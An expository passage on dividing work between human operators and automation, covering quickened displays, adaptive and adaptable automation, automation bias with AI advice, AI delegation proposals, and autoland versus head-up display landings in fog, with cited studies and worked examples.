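The spacecraft returns to the line and settles there without overshooting. If it starts at rest 10 metres away, it is about 14 centimetres away after 6.3 seconds, when the spacecraft without quickening would be back where it started. The operator is no more skilled than before and still pushes against the marker on the display. But the marker reaches the centre after one second, when the spacecraft is still 7.4 metres from the line, and then crosses to the other side, so the operator's usual push brakes the spacecraft at the right time.

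Both equations leave out the operator's reaction delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and no quickening, each swing is nearly twice as large as the one before. With quickening, the swings still die out, and would do so with any delay up to about 0.65 seconds. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969) describes pilots who get into growing swings like these because their corrections always come too late, so that each one makes the aircraft swing further. Sometimes they can stop the swings by letting go of the controls and waiting for the air to damp the motion.

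Some vehicles are even harder to control than the spacecraft. In *An Extension of the Quickened Display for Manual Control*, Tomizuka and Tam write that a person who sees only the current error finds it very difficult or even impossible to control systems with at least one more stage of lag than the spacecraft and little natural damping. Quickened displays were also used in airline cockpits. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, links them to the jet airliners of the 1950s, which were faster and less stable than earlier propeller aircraft and needed very precise control on approach.

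### What a quickened display hides

In the example, the marker sits at the centre of the display while the spacecraft is still 7.4 metres from the line, so an operator who takes the marker for the spacecraft's true position will be wrong by 7.4 metres. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, describes a pilot who has to climb suddenly to avoid a mountain. The marker moves to the safe position well before a large aircraft does, so the pilot may think for a moment that the correction was big enough.

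Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues (1965), in *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions*, measured how far the display can differ from the true situation. Ten employees of an aircraft company, with no experience of flying or tracking, used a stick to try to keep a dot on a pair of crosshairs. The stick set the acceleration of a simulated vehicle, as in the spacecraft example, and the vehicle had to follow a target that moved unpredictably. After 400 practice trials each, they did further trials with no quickening, with speed added to the display, and with both speed and acceleration added. The scores below are the squared error relative to the target's own movement, so lower is better.

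| Quickening | True error | Error on the display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Speed only | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Speed and acceleration | 0.35 | 0.06 |

With full quickening, people kept the dot much closer to the crosshairs, but the vehicle strayed further from its target. The difference in true error between no quickening and quickening with speed alone could be chance, but full quickening was clearly worse than either. A meter showed the subjects their true error after every trial, but they still could not overcome the problem.

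The cause is the moving target. In the example, the spacecraft had to return to a fixed line and end with zero speed. Suppose the line instead moves sideways at 3 metres a second. An operator who keeps the displayed error at zero will match that speed but always stay 6 metres behind, because the display treats the speed needed to keep up as part of the spacecraft's position. An operator without quickening would see the gap and could close it. Birmingham and Taylor knew about this and had asked for a correcting circuit, an "antibias network", whenever the target does anything except jump to a new place and stay there. Verdi and colleagues tested displays without this network, so their result is evidence against omitting it, not against quickening in general.

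Verdi and colleagues also estimated how much each person was anticipating. Without quickening, people moved the stick as if they were looking about 0.6 seconds ahead in one direction and 0.9 seconds in the other. With full quickening, this fell almost to zero. The display had taken over the prediction, as Birmingham and Taylor wanted. But a person who has stopped predicting where the vehicle will go relies entirely on the designer's formula, which in this case was wrong for the job.

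Neal tested whether showing the true position as well would help. Eighteen participants tracked a moving target with the true position, the quickened signal or both. After two minutes, people with only the quickened signal did about as well as those with both, and those with only the true position did worse. After ten minutes, the quickened signal alone gave the worst results and the combined display the best. Neal concluded that the ranking depends on practice. This is probably because people who can see the true position learn to anticipate for themselves, so the quickened signal helps them less. Showing both also crowds the display, which matters on a HUD, where every symbol covers some of the outside view.

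### Why not use a real amplifier?

The spacecraft example also poses a problem for anyone who wants to keep the operator. A computer that can calculate x + 2x' for a display can send the same signal straight to the controls, acting as an autopilot. It follows the same rule as the operator, with less delay and without getting tired. If the operator only amplifies a signal, simplifying the task also makes it easier to automate.

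Cost used to be a good reason to simplify the operator's task instead of automating it. Dooley (1962), in *Transfer of Training Between Tracking Tasks Employing Quickened and Unquickened Displays*, accepted that engineers could usually design a machine to take over any specific steering task. But the more complicated automatic systems were difficult and expensive to build and usually suited only one application, whereas a person is flexible. Dooley therefore thought it more practical to simplify the task when a job needed more accuracy than people normally achieve. By 1980, cheap microprocessors had removed much of the cost of automation.

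Bekey raised the amplifier question and gave answers that don't depend on cost. Even in the simplest tracking task, a person turns what they see into a movement, which is more than amplifying. People can also pick out a faint signal in noise, watch for unlikely events, and change how they control a vehicle when the vehicle changes. A pilot of a high-performance jet, for example, can switch to a different way of flying within two to five seconds after the system that keeps the aircraft stable fails. But Bekey granted that engineers might build an autopilot to do all of this, and wrote that outside a few simple cases nobody had a clear measure of how useful a person was compared with an automatic device.

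Machines have since caught up on much of this, as they have on the Fitts list. People's remaining advantage is mostly in adapting to failures that no designer foresaw. Billings cites the United Airlines DC-10 whose engine failure in 1989 disabled the hydraulic systems that move the control surfaces. The crew steered towards Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two engines still running. The aircraft crashed on landing, but more than half of those on board survived.

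This is a strong reason to have skilled pilots on board, but it doesn't show that they should steer in normal flight. A supporter of autoland can say that the pilot should watch while the machine flies and take over in an emergency. Rejecting this arrangement also requires believing that someone who has been acting copes better with a sudden failure than someone who has been watching. Most of the later case for simplification depends on this belief.

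### Involved and informed

Billings, at NASA's Ames Research Center, called his design philosophy human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. He started from the pilot in command's legal responsibility for the flight and derived the other requirements from it. To stay in command, pilots must have an active role, which requires continuing information about the flight. Because automated systems fail, pilots must also be able to monitor them, which is possible only if the systems behave predictably. Billings also wanted the machines to monitor the pilots, and each to have information about the other's goals.

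He advised designers to try simplifying a task before automating it. If a system is simple enough, he wrote, automation may not be necessary. If designers cannot simplify a task, or if it leaves a person too little time, they have to automate it. Automatic ground collision avoidance would clearly meet this standard, since a pilot who has fainted cannot respond in time. The case for autoland is less clear, because designers have found ways to make landing in fog easier for the pilot.

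Billings wrote that accident rates had stayed level or fallen during ten years of flying highly automated aircraft with two pilots, but he saw a new type of accident in which pilots and automation interacted badly. Before two take-off accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently didn't check that they had set up the aircraft correctly, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them didn't work. The warning began as a backup for the pilots' own check, but Billings suspected that years of reliable service had turned such backups into the main defence. This is a problem for people who want machines to check humans, as Fitts and colleagues did, because a reliable checker can make the human less careful.

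The US Federal Aviation Administration turned several of these ideas into design rules. Under the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 human factors standard, designers should automate a function only if this improves the system's performance "without reducing human involvement, situation awareness, or human performance". Another rule requires users to have an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks", whatever the level of automation, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. The standard credits both rules to Billings's 1991 report.

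Billings used "involved" loosely in his rule on involvement. A pilot could be involved by controlling the aircraft directly or by managing the people and machines that control it. A pilot who sets up an autoland, follows its progress and is ready to abandon it is therefore involved, despite doing less of the steering. Read literally, the rule would be much stricter, because nearly all automation reduces someone's involvement in something. Billings's philosophy rules out leaving the pilot idle or ignorant, but it doesn't decide between autoland and flying by hand. Even the FAA's rules leave room for a machine to overrule a person who has too little time to decide.

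In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that the problem was poor feedback from automatic equipment, not too much automation. Human crew members naturally keep talking about the job, but he argued that automatic equipment failed to give comparable feedback. In one of Billings's cases that fits this argument, a China Airlines Boeing 747 had an accident off San Francisco after its automation reached the limits of what it could correct, either without warning the crew or without the crew noticing. A human copilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls to keep an aircraft straight would probably have mentioned it.

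If Norman is right, designers could leave the steering with the machine and have it report what it is doing, especially when it is working unusually hard. That would be a much smaller change than giving the task back to the pilot. But Norman also thought that automation had stopped at a bad point, capable enough to take over from people but not to handle every abnormal situation or talk about its work as a person would. He recommended making it either less intelligent or more so, which gives some support both to people who want the pilot to fly and to people who want the machine to do everything.

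In a later essay, Norman applied the argument to cars. At the time, California and other states allowed automated cars on highways if a trained driver sat ready to take over. Norman objected that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" and supervisors learn to expect it to do its job. Chris Urmson used much the same reasoning at Google to justify removing the driver. So an objection to partly automated systems doesn't by itself justify keeping the operator. Anyone arguing for that must also show that an easier task holds a person's attention better than supervision does.

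### Flying with the stick and throttle

Neither good feedback nor steering guarantees that an operator is thinking about the feedback. A pilot who follows a guidance cue is in the loop by Barshi's definition, but could follow it accurately with little idea of where the aircraft is. The subjects in Verdi and colleagues' study came close to this when they stopped anticipating and kept the dot centred while the vehicle drifted from its target.

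A reasonable defence of the cue is that easier steering leaves a pilot more attention for the runway, the weather and the engines, which a good display can show alongside the cue. But nothing makes the pilot use the spare attention this way. A different approach is to leave the operator the choices as well as the movements. *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes a cockpit they designed around that idea at NASA's Langley Research Center.

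In most modern airliners, a pilot can command the aircraft with the stick and throttle, by setting the autopilot on a panel, or by programming a route into the flight management system. SAFEdeck keeps only the stick and throttle. The crew can still plan the whole flight in advance, but the aircraft doesn't follow the plan automatically. To follow an airway, the pilot flies to it, lines up, selects it and pulls a trigger on the stick, and the automation then follows it. When the airway ends or the route changes, the pilot has to make the turn by hand and connect to the next part.

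Schutte and colleagues explain this with a drive from New York to Orlando. The car would drive itself along the interstate, but the driver would have to steer it onto each new road. Driving a long straight stretch gives little practice in handling a car, while at each junction the driver must know where the car is and where it is going. Steering at the junctions therefore keeps the driver aware and gives useful practice.

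The machine also has to make up for the pilot's weak points, especially forgetting to act at the right time. It announces each coming turn and then signals when to make it. If the pilot still does nothing, the aircraft makes the next planned turn itself, but sounds a warning that takes effort to silence, so that pilots don't find it convenient to leave every turn to the machine. If the pilot misses another turn, the system declares an emergency and lands at the nearest suitable airport.

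SAFEdeck is not a pure example of simplification, because the automation flies most of the distance. It also gives up the idea behind the Fitts list. Schutte and colleagues deliberately give the pilot some tasks, parts of which a machine could do better, to prepare the pilot for emergencies. The pilot's work in normal flight is therefore justified only if it really helps when something goes wrong.

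The researchers tested a simplified version of SAFEdeck in a simulator with 24 pilots who had many flying hours but were not qualified to fly on instruments alone. Each pilot planned and flew four flights of about an hour. The researchers compared SAFEdeck with manual control and with full automation of the kind in modern airliners. They also made the automation fail and timed how long pilots took to notice. Pilots noticed the failure sooner with SAFEdeck than with full automation. They rated their mental demand and effort lower with SAFEdeck than with manual control, and preferred SAFEdeck to both.

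The faster detection directly supports the belief that people who keep acting notice failures sooner than people who watch, but the evidence is limited. SAFEdeck's designers ran the test, the simulator reproduced only part of the job, and an hour-long flight cannot show how pilots would behave after years of the same routine. Most other measures also favoured SAFEdeck, but those differences could have been due to chance. Because SAFEdeck differs from full automation in several ways, the test also doesn't show whether the hand flying, the repeated choices or the single set of controls led to the faster detection.

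Pilots might come to treat the compulsory turns as a chore. The FAA's rule calls for meaningful tasks, and a turn the machine could obviously make may stop feeling meaningful once the pilot has made it many times. Schutte and colleagues answered a different criticism, that bringing back hand flying was a step backwards. They claim a crew with SAFEdeck can do everything crews can do now, just as precisely and efficiently. Their next step was to build the complete system and test it.

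### Mindell's "perfect 5"

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a pilot, made the broadest version of the case in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. He attacks three myths about automation. The myth of linear progress is that machines move naturally from human control to remote control to full autonomy. The myth of replacement is that machines take over human jobs one at a time. The myth of full autonomy is that a machine can work entirely without people, when in fact its designers, programmers and supervisors have shaped what it does.

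Mindell's evidence is mostly historical. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) relays his account of undersea exploration, where engineers had expected fully automated submersibles to be the next step. As communications improved, vehicles turned out to be more useful when they kept even a little contact with the people supervising them. Planners at first expected the Apollo moon missions to be fully automated too, with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, including the landings, with the computer's help. In airliners, Mindell says, pilots are "the glue" that holds imperfect technical systems together, because they constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

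Mindell uses Sheridan's ten-step scale to express the lesson, saying that the digital computer let Apollo's designers build a less automated spacecraft, closer to "the perfect 5". This is a good slogan but a vague design rule. At step 5 the computer acts once the person approves, which is quite different from steering with a quickened display. Calling the design a 5 also makes it sound like a compromise between human and machine, although the Apollo computer gave the astronauts more control by doing more. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this problem by treating human control and computer automation as separate quantities, so a design can have a high level of both. He also accepts that some situations need full control by one side.

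Mindell predicted that technology would gradually reduce drivers' workload, but that Google's fully driverless approach would not be the most successful one. He called it "more brittle" and less functional than automation centred on people, because the car has to identify every nearby object, have perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He also said people were uncomfortable ceding control of their driving to a large, opaque company.

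Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in several American cities, which is clear evidence against the idea that fully driverless cars would fail as a practical product. Their passengers have evidently accepted the loss of control. Mindell's historical examples were probably a poor guide here. Astronauts, airline pilots and submersible crews are few and highly trained. Taxi drivers are a large part of the cost of each ride, so a company gains much more by removing them. A taxi can also stay in one mapped area, while a spacecraft has to deal with places nobody has visited.

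Other parts of Mindell's argument hold up better. He observed that even the most advanced vehicles in other fields still had a person in the network, and Waymo's cars still have remote assistants. The cars' trouble with closed lanes resembles the brittleness he described. But an assistant who answers occasional questions for dozens of cars is not the driver Mindell wanted to keep. The injury figures also show that a brittle system can still have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

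His forecast was also about which model would do best, and that question remains open for privately owned cars, nearly all of which still need a driver. The partial automation that carmakers sell mostly requires drivers to supervise, the role that Mindell's allies in aviation warned against. Its disappointing safety record is therefore weak evidence about a car designed on their principles. Such a car would keep the driver steering or making the choices and use its sensors to make both easier.

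## The case for changing the operator's share as conditions change

A pilot can have almost nothing to do at cruise and too much to do on a rough approach half an hour later. A division of work fixed in advance, whether it removes tasks or simplifies them, is therefore likely to be wrong for part of the flight. Some researchers would instead move work to the machine when the operator is overloaded or out of time, and return it when the operator is idle or needs practice. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people within a band of "proper" workload.

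Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation*, repeat Wiener's complaint that much ordinary automation is "clumsy", because it helps when the operator doesn't need it and adds work when the operator is busy. If a controller changes the runway late in a descent, for example, the crew have to reprogram the flight management system during their busiest minutes.

In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to take over a task or return it, while in adaptable automation the person decides. Automatic ground collision avoidance is adaptive because it takes control of an F-16 without the pilot's approval. An ordinary autopilot is harder to classify. Sheridan counts nearly all aviation automation as adaptable because the pilot sets the mode. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, call the autopilot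 static because its level of automation stays the same until the pilot steps in.

### Triggers

An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing the operator's share of the work. One option is a critical event, such as the start of a surprise attack, which could switch on all of an aircraft's defences. Event triggers are easy to understand, but they work only for events that designers foresaw, and they don't account for how well the operator is coping. A system can also measure the operator's performance and act when it falls below a threshold. This allows for differences between people, but the system responds only after performance has dropped.

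Physiological signs such as pupil size and heart rate might reveal overload before it causes mistakes. But Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, say these signals are noisy and vary from person to person, and that using them to switch automation reliably is not yet feasible. They instead used a model that estimates workload from the tasks in progress. Such a model needs no sensors, but it gives the same estimate for a novice and a veteran.

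Even an accurate trigger may not show whether to give the operator more work or less. In a 1996 experiment led by Raja Parasuraman, people who missed too many failures got a task back from the machine. In a 2009 experiment, also his, people who missed too many changes on a map got more help from the machine. Both responses were reasonable, because the people in 1996 had probably stopped paying attention and those in 2009 had too much to do. A system in a real cockpit might have only the falling score, which would not show which problem the operator had.

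Workload triggers can also make a system switch back and forth. Suppose a machine takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above 70 out of 100 and returns it when workload falls below 50. The task accounts for 30 points. An operator at 75 loses the task and drops to 45, so the machine returns it, which puts the operator back at 75. Returning the task only below 40 would stop the switching, but an operator whose workload settled at 45 would then never get the task back.

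### Returning a task for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly doing a task by hand makes people better at monitoring it afterwards. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task, managed the fuel and watched for failures in an automated system that looked after the engines. All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation.

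In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only the people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. The control groups never got the task back. After the machine resumed the task, the first two groups detected significantly more failures. The gain outlasted the manual period, but at most 40 minutes of the experiment remained, too little to show whether it would last through a long flight or a career.

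Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested returning the task for shorter periods, more often, and got a less encouraging result. Fifty-four undergraduates each did four 25-minute sessions, and half got the task back for five minutes at a time. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had the task, but the improvement did not last once the task was automated again. Five minutes may be too short, or the 1996 gain may depend on some other feature of that experiment. With only nine people in each condition, Jones could also have missed a modest effect. If people are more alert only while they have the task, returning it now and then does little for the rest of the shift.

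### Giving help only when it is needed

Most other experiments have shifted work from the operator to the machine. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe one by Hilburn and colleagues (1997), in which military air traffic controllers used a computer aid that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. Pupil size and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on, apparently because an aid that people don't need is one more thing to attend to.

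Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 young adults run simulated five-minute scouting missions. They identified targets seen by a robot aircraft, directed a ground vehicle, answered radio calls and watched for icons that moved on a map. A computer aid could take over identifying the targets. In one condition, it always came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on then only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon moves so far.

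| | No aid | Aid always on from halfway | Aid on from halfway if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, but weak evidence that it helped more for being adaptive. People did so badly in the first half that the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, which made the two conditions with an aid almost identical. Something other than the adapting must therefore explain most of the adaptive condition's advantage.

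A wider review, *Teaming with Technology*, reports that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Gains in trust depend on people being able to see why the system changed and override it quickly.

### Dividing a task into pieces

At every handover, the operator has to make some effort to work out what the machine was doing before they can carry on. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, considers this a serious problem for any design that regularly passes whole tasks back and forth. A designer can instead split a task into parts. On a flight close to the ground, for example, the machine could control the height while the pilot steers left and right, although the pilot would still have to monitor the height.

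In a simulator study with 12 pilots, Hancock tested splitting the work of attacking ground targets between pilot and computer. The pilots also had to follow a flight path and respond to warning lights and gauges. With full automation, the computer found each target, chose the weapon and fired it. With partial automation, the pilot made the final decision to fire. The pilots followed the path most accurately with full automation and least accurately with none, but they responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation (3.28 seconds) than with full automation (3.81 seconds).

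Half a second of response time is hard to weigh against a slightly more accurate path, but Hancock read the results as support for leaving the firing decision with the pilot. The trials lasted only four to six minutes, leaving little time for boredom, and the pilots' workload ratings did not differ between conditions. The partial version is also close to simplifying the task, since the machine prepares the action and the pilot takes it.

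The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American review of research for the military, suggests that how a task is split and how long the machine has it both matter. It cites work by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected how well people understood the situation, while the time spent under automation mainly affected their workload. Changing only the timing may therefore reduce an operator's workload without improving their understanding of the situation.

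### Who should do the switching

Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that operators may be unable to predict a system that changes itself. A pilot who already has trouble tracking how the autopilot is doing a task would also have to track whether it is doing the task at all. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo replied that several simulations had not found this problem, but conceded that the result might not hold in practice.

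Adaptable automation reduces this problem, because people know about a change they made themselves. But it also gives them another decision to make, and the National Academies report notes that operators can be too busy to make it, so they may not get help when they need it most. The report also describes a review by Calhoun (2021), which found that adaptable systems generally did better than adaptive ones on workload, performance and preference, though few studies had compared them.

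Designers can make delegating quicker. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) borrowed the idea of a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made plan shared with the automation, and can specify as much of the detail as time allows. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

The machine can also propose a change and let the person accept it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared this with forced handovers in a study of 24 Army aviators, who did four tasks at once in a simulator. A model calculated workload from the tasks in progress, including a forecast for the next five seconds, and selected a task for the machine to take over. In some sessions the machine took it automatically, and in others it did so only if the pilot agreed. The pilots understood the situation better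 in the sessions that required their agreement, and they spent less time checking the tasks they had handed over. Having to decide did not significantly raise their workload overall.

They also tested a display that explained the machine's state and reasons. They expected it to reduce workload, but it increased workload, and the pilots understood the situation better without it. This casts some doubt on the advice in *Teaming with Technology* that changes should be transparent, and on Norman's argument that automation needs to give more feedback. The explanation gave the pilots more to read when they were already doing four things at once. Letting operators choose how much the machine explains may not solve this. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that the choice made people no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

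This experiment gives good support to the preference for agreed handovers, although one of its several analyses linked forced handovers to better understanding. That preference can't apply to a pilot who has fainted. Sheridan thinks the machine should take control when the person must act within a well-defined time and hasn't, if only to give the person time to recover. He doubts that designers can always define that time or say how long the machine should wait.

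### Answering before the AI does

When an AI system gives advice, the work can be divided within a single decision, with the person forming a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated battle in which a decision aid improved people's choices when it was right and made them much worse when it was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people had learned to rely on it.

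*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three interfaces meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. One made them answer before seeing the advice and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the last showed it only if they asked. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Other participants either saw its advice immediately, with an explanation, or had no AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

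| | No AI | Immediate advice | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The three interfaces prevented some of the damage from bad advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the advice was bad. The interfaces also didn't improve results overall, apparently because people who had to think first fixed more of the AI's errors but went wrong more often when it was right. By a rough calculation from these averages, they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. This trade-off gets worse as AI becomes more accurate.

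The three interfaces did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People rated them as more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to choose one that leads users to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the three interfaces.

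Having people answer before they see the AI's answer suits questions with a definite answer. It is harder to see how to apply this when an AI drafts a document, because writing a version first would take most of the time the AI was supposed to save. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treated this as an open question and adapted the interfaces for people who write with an AI.

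### AI systems that give work to people

AI agents can now do long tasks and pass parts of them to other agents or to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that the amount of human involvement should depend on the task and change with it. In uncertain situations, it proposes that agents call on a person as problems come up, instead of stopping at checkpoints fixed in advance. It also proposes that AI systems sometimes pass tasks to people so that people stay able to do the work.

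This resembles the ten-minute returns of 1996, but it sacrifices more accuracy if the AI is much better at the task. Suppose an AI gets 95% of cases right, a person gets 80% right, and the person does one case in 20. Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.25%. That loss may be acceptable if the practice helps the person catch a serious error later, but the proposal includes no experiment showing that it does. The AI could reduce the loss by doing the same cases in the background and pointing out disagreements after the person answers.

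Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that software already assigns work to people in ride-hailing and deliveries, and that research links these systems to stress and worse jobs. Workers may also resent tasks that they know the machine could do better, much as pilots might resent SAFEdeck's compulsory turns. The safest tasks to give people are those whose results are easy to check and undo, such as drafting an email, but practice on these may do little to prepare someone for a decision that can't be undone.

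## Landing in fog: head-up display or automatic landing

Proposals for sharing work between people and AI agents are too new to have much of a record. But airlines have been landing in fog for decades, some with autoland and some with a pilot flying by hand using a head-up display (HUD). American regulators set the same limits on where the aircraft may touch down in both cases, so these two designs are easier to compare than most.

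### What the pilot can see

An airliner normally descends toward the runway at an angle of 3 degrees. At 140 knots (161 miles an hour), a typical approach speed for a Boeing 737, it moves forward about 236 feet and down about 12 feet every second.

Runway visual range is an estimate of how far along the runway a pilot can see. Instruments beside the runway measure how much the fog dims or scatters light, and the estimate also accounts for the runway lights. The FAA warns in *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO) for Takeoff, Landing* (2018) that fog can be patchy and that the pilot may see more or less than the instruments indicate.

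Decision height is the height by which the pilot must have seen enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. Otherwise, the pilot has to go around, which means climbing away to try again or land elsewhere.

Authorities use these two limits to sort landings into categories. The table shows the usual lowest American limits and how long an aircraft at 140 knots takes to cover the distance the pilot can see.

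| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 1,800 feet | 8 seconds |
| II | 100 feet | 1,200 feet | 5 seconds |
| III, if a single fault can stop the landing | 50 feet | 600 feet | 2.5 seconds |
| III, if the landing can continue after any single fault | None | 300 feet | 1.3 seconds |

In Category III conditions, the pilot sees too little to land by eye. At a height of 50 feet, an aircraft on a 3-degree path is still about 950 feet short of the spot it is heading for, so a pilot who can see 600 feet can't see that spot. The FAA considers this visibility enough to confirm the aircraft's position but not to land without guidance. So an autopilot or a pilot must keep following guidance until touchdown.

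Pilots and older documents divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. IIIa covers landings with at least 600 or 700 feet of visibility, and the other two cover anything worse. The FAA (2012) dropped these labels from its regulations, and ICAO (2024), the United Nations aviation agency, has removed them from its manual. Two commenters on the American change feared that it would let aircraft with less redundant equipment fly to limits meant for those with more. The FAA's 2018 criteria still distinguish between the two kinds of equipment, because each limit depends on what the equipment can do after a fault.

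### How autoland works

The runway's instrument landing system transmits two radio signals. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glide slope marks the descent path. Each signal carries two tones, which are equally strong only on the correct path. The receiver compares the tones to work out how far the aircraft is off the path and in which direction, and the autopilot steers to make them equal.

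An aircraft that followed the glide slope all the way would hit the runway at about 12 feet a second. At about 50 feet, the autopilot therefore begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent. It gets its height from a radio altimeter, which times radio waves reflected from the ground. A common kind of flare rule reduces the descent rate as the height, h, falls:

descent rate = h/T + c

Suppose c, the descent rate at touchdown, is 2 feet a second, and T is 4.8 seconds. The aircraft then descends at 12.4 feet a second at a height of 50 feet and 6.2 at 20 feet. The flare takes nearly nine seconds, during which the aircraft covers about 2,100 feet. If it had kept descending at 12.4 feet a second, it would have reached the ground in four seconds. After touchdown, an autopilot with a rollout function lowers the nose and follows the localizer along the runway until the aircraft has slowed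 to a safe taxiing speed.

The radio altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below, which may not be level with the runway. In *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, the FAA asks manufacturers to examine how their systems behave over a sloping runway, a hilltop runway, and a 20-foot sea wall just before the runway begins, where the measured height drops by 20 feet almost instantly.

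A fault close to the ground would be dangerous, so the equipment has to detect its own faults. A fail-passive system switches off without disturbing the flight path, and the pilot then has to go around or, if it is safer, continue the landing. Such a system can run two calculations side by side and disconnect when they disagree, because it cannot tell which one is wrong.

A fail-operational system can lose any single component and still complete the landing. Three autopilots can do this because the two that agree override the third. Two autopilots can also do it if each has a pair of channels, because the autopilot whose channels disagree switches off and the other keeps flying. Crews using these systems normally have an alert height, at or below 200 feet, instead of a decision height. They abandon the approach if a redundant part fails above the alert height. After a failure below that height,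 the aircraft can land using the remaining parts, and the pilot doesn't need to see the runway.

An invented example shows how much a third autopilot helps. Suppose an autopilot fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and an aircraft spends 20 seconds below its alert height. The chance that the autopilot fails in that time is 1 in 180,000. If two autopilots have to agree, a failure of either one stops the landing, so the chance doubles to 1 in 90,000. With three, at least two have to fail in the same 20 seconds, which would happen about once in 11 billion landings if failures were independent. The true benefit is smaller because real failures are not fully independent. Autopilots may share software, electrical power or a faulty signal from the ground.

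Redundancy also makes autoland expensive. According to AIN's *Category III landings come to bizav*, autoland required three autopilot channels for every axis of control, an equally redundant automatic throttle, backup radios, and frequent crew training. For decades, the cost kept most regional airlines and business jets from using it.

### How a pilot lands with a HUD

*Issues and Knowledge Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays in Air Transports* (Zuschlag and Hayashi, 2003), a review for the FAA, describes a typical airliner's HUD. A projector above the pilot's head casts symbols onto a sheet of glass between the pilot and the windshield. The glass reflects the symbols' colour and lets other light through. The optics make the rays from each symbol parallel, so the symbols look as far away as the runway and the pilot can see both in focus. A pilot who relies on the instrument panel has to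 look up at the last moment, refocus and find the runway.

The HUD draws a flight-path symbol over the real scene to show where the aircraft is going, which is often not where its nose is pointing. An airliner on approach usually flies slightly nose-up while it descends, and in a crosswind it may point a few degrees to one side of its track. If nothing changes, the aircraft will reach whatever the symbol covers. In clear weather, the pilot can place the symbol on the touchdown area. In fog, the pilot can instead place it 3 degrees below the HUD's horizon line.

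An aircraft that descends at the correct angle of 3 degrees but is 100 feet too high will land about 1,900 feet too far along the runway. To prevent this, the computer combines the aircraft's distance from the two radio paths with its motion and moves the guidance cue to show the correction, much as a quickened display does. The pilot then keeps the flight-path symbol over the cue. To draw these symbols accurately, the HUD needs inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement without outside signals. Johnson (1990), in *Alaska Airlines Experience with the HGS-1000 Head Up Guidance System*, credits the arrival of reasonably priced inertial systems with making such a HUD worthwhile for commercial airlines.

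A separate cue guides the flare. On the Embraer 195 that AIN's reporter flew, this cue appears below the aircraft symbol at 100 feet and becomes a circle with crosshairs at 50 feet. It then rises, and the pilot pulls the nose up to follow it. The reporter had never piloted a jet airliner, but landed smoothly on a demonstration flight. The landing shows how easy a good cue can make the steering, but it isn't evidence that a novice could land in fog, because the runway was visible from a mile away, the throttles were automatic, and a test pilot in the next seat did everything else.

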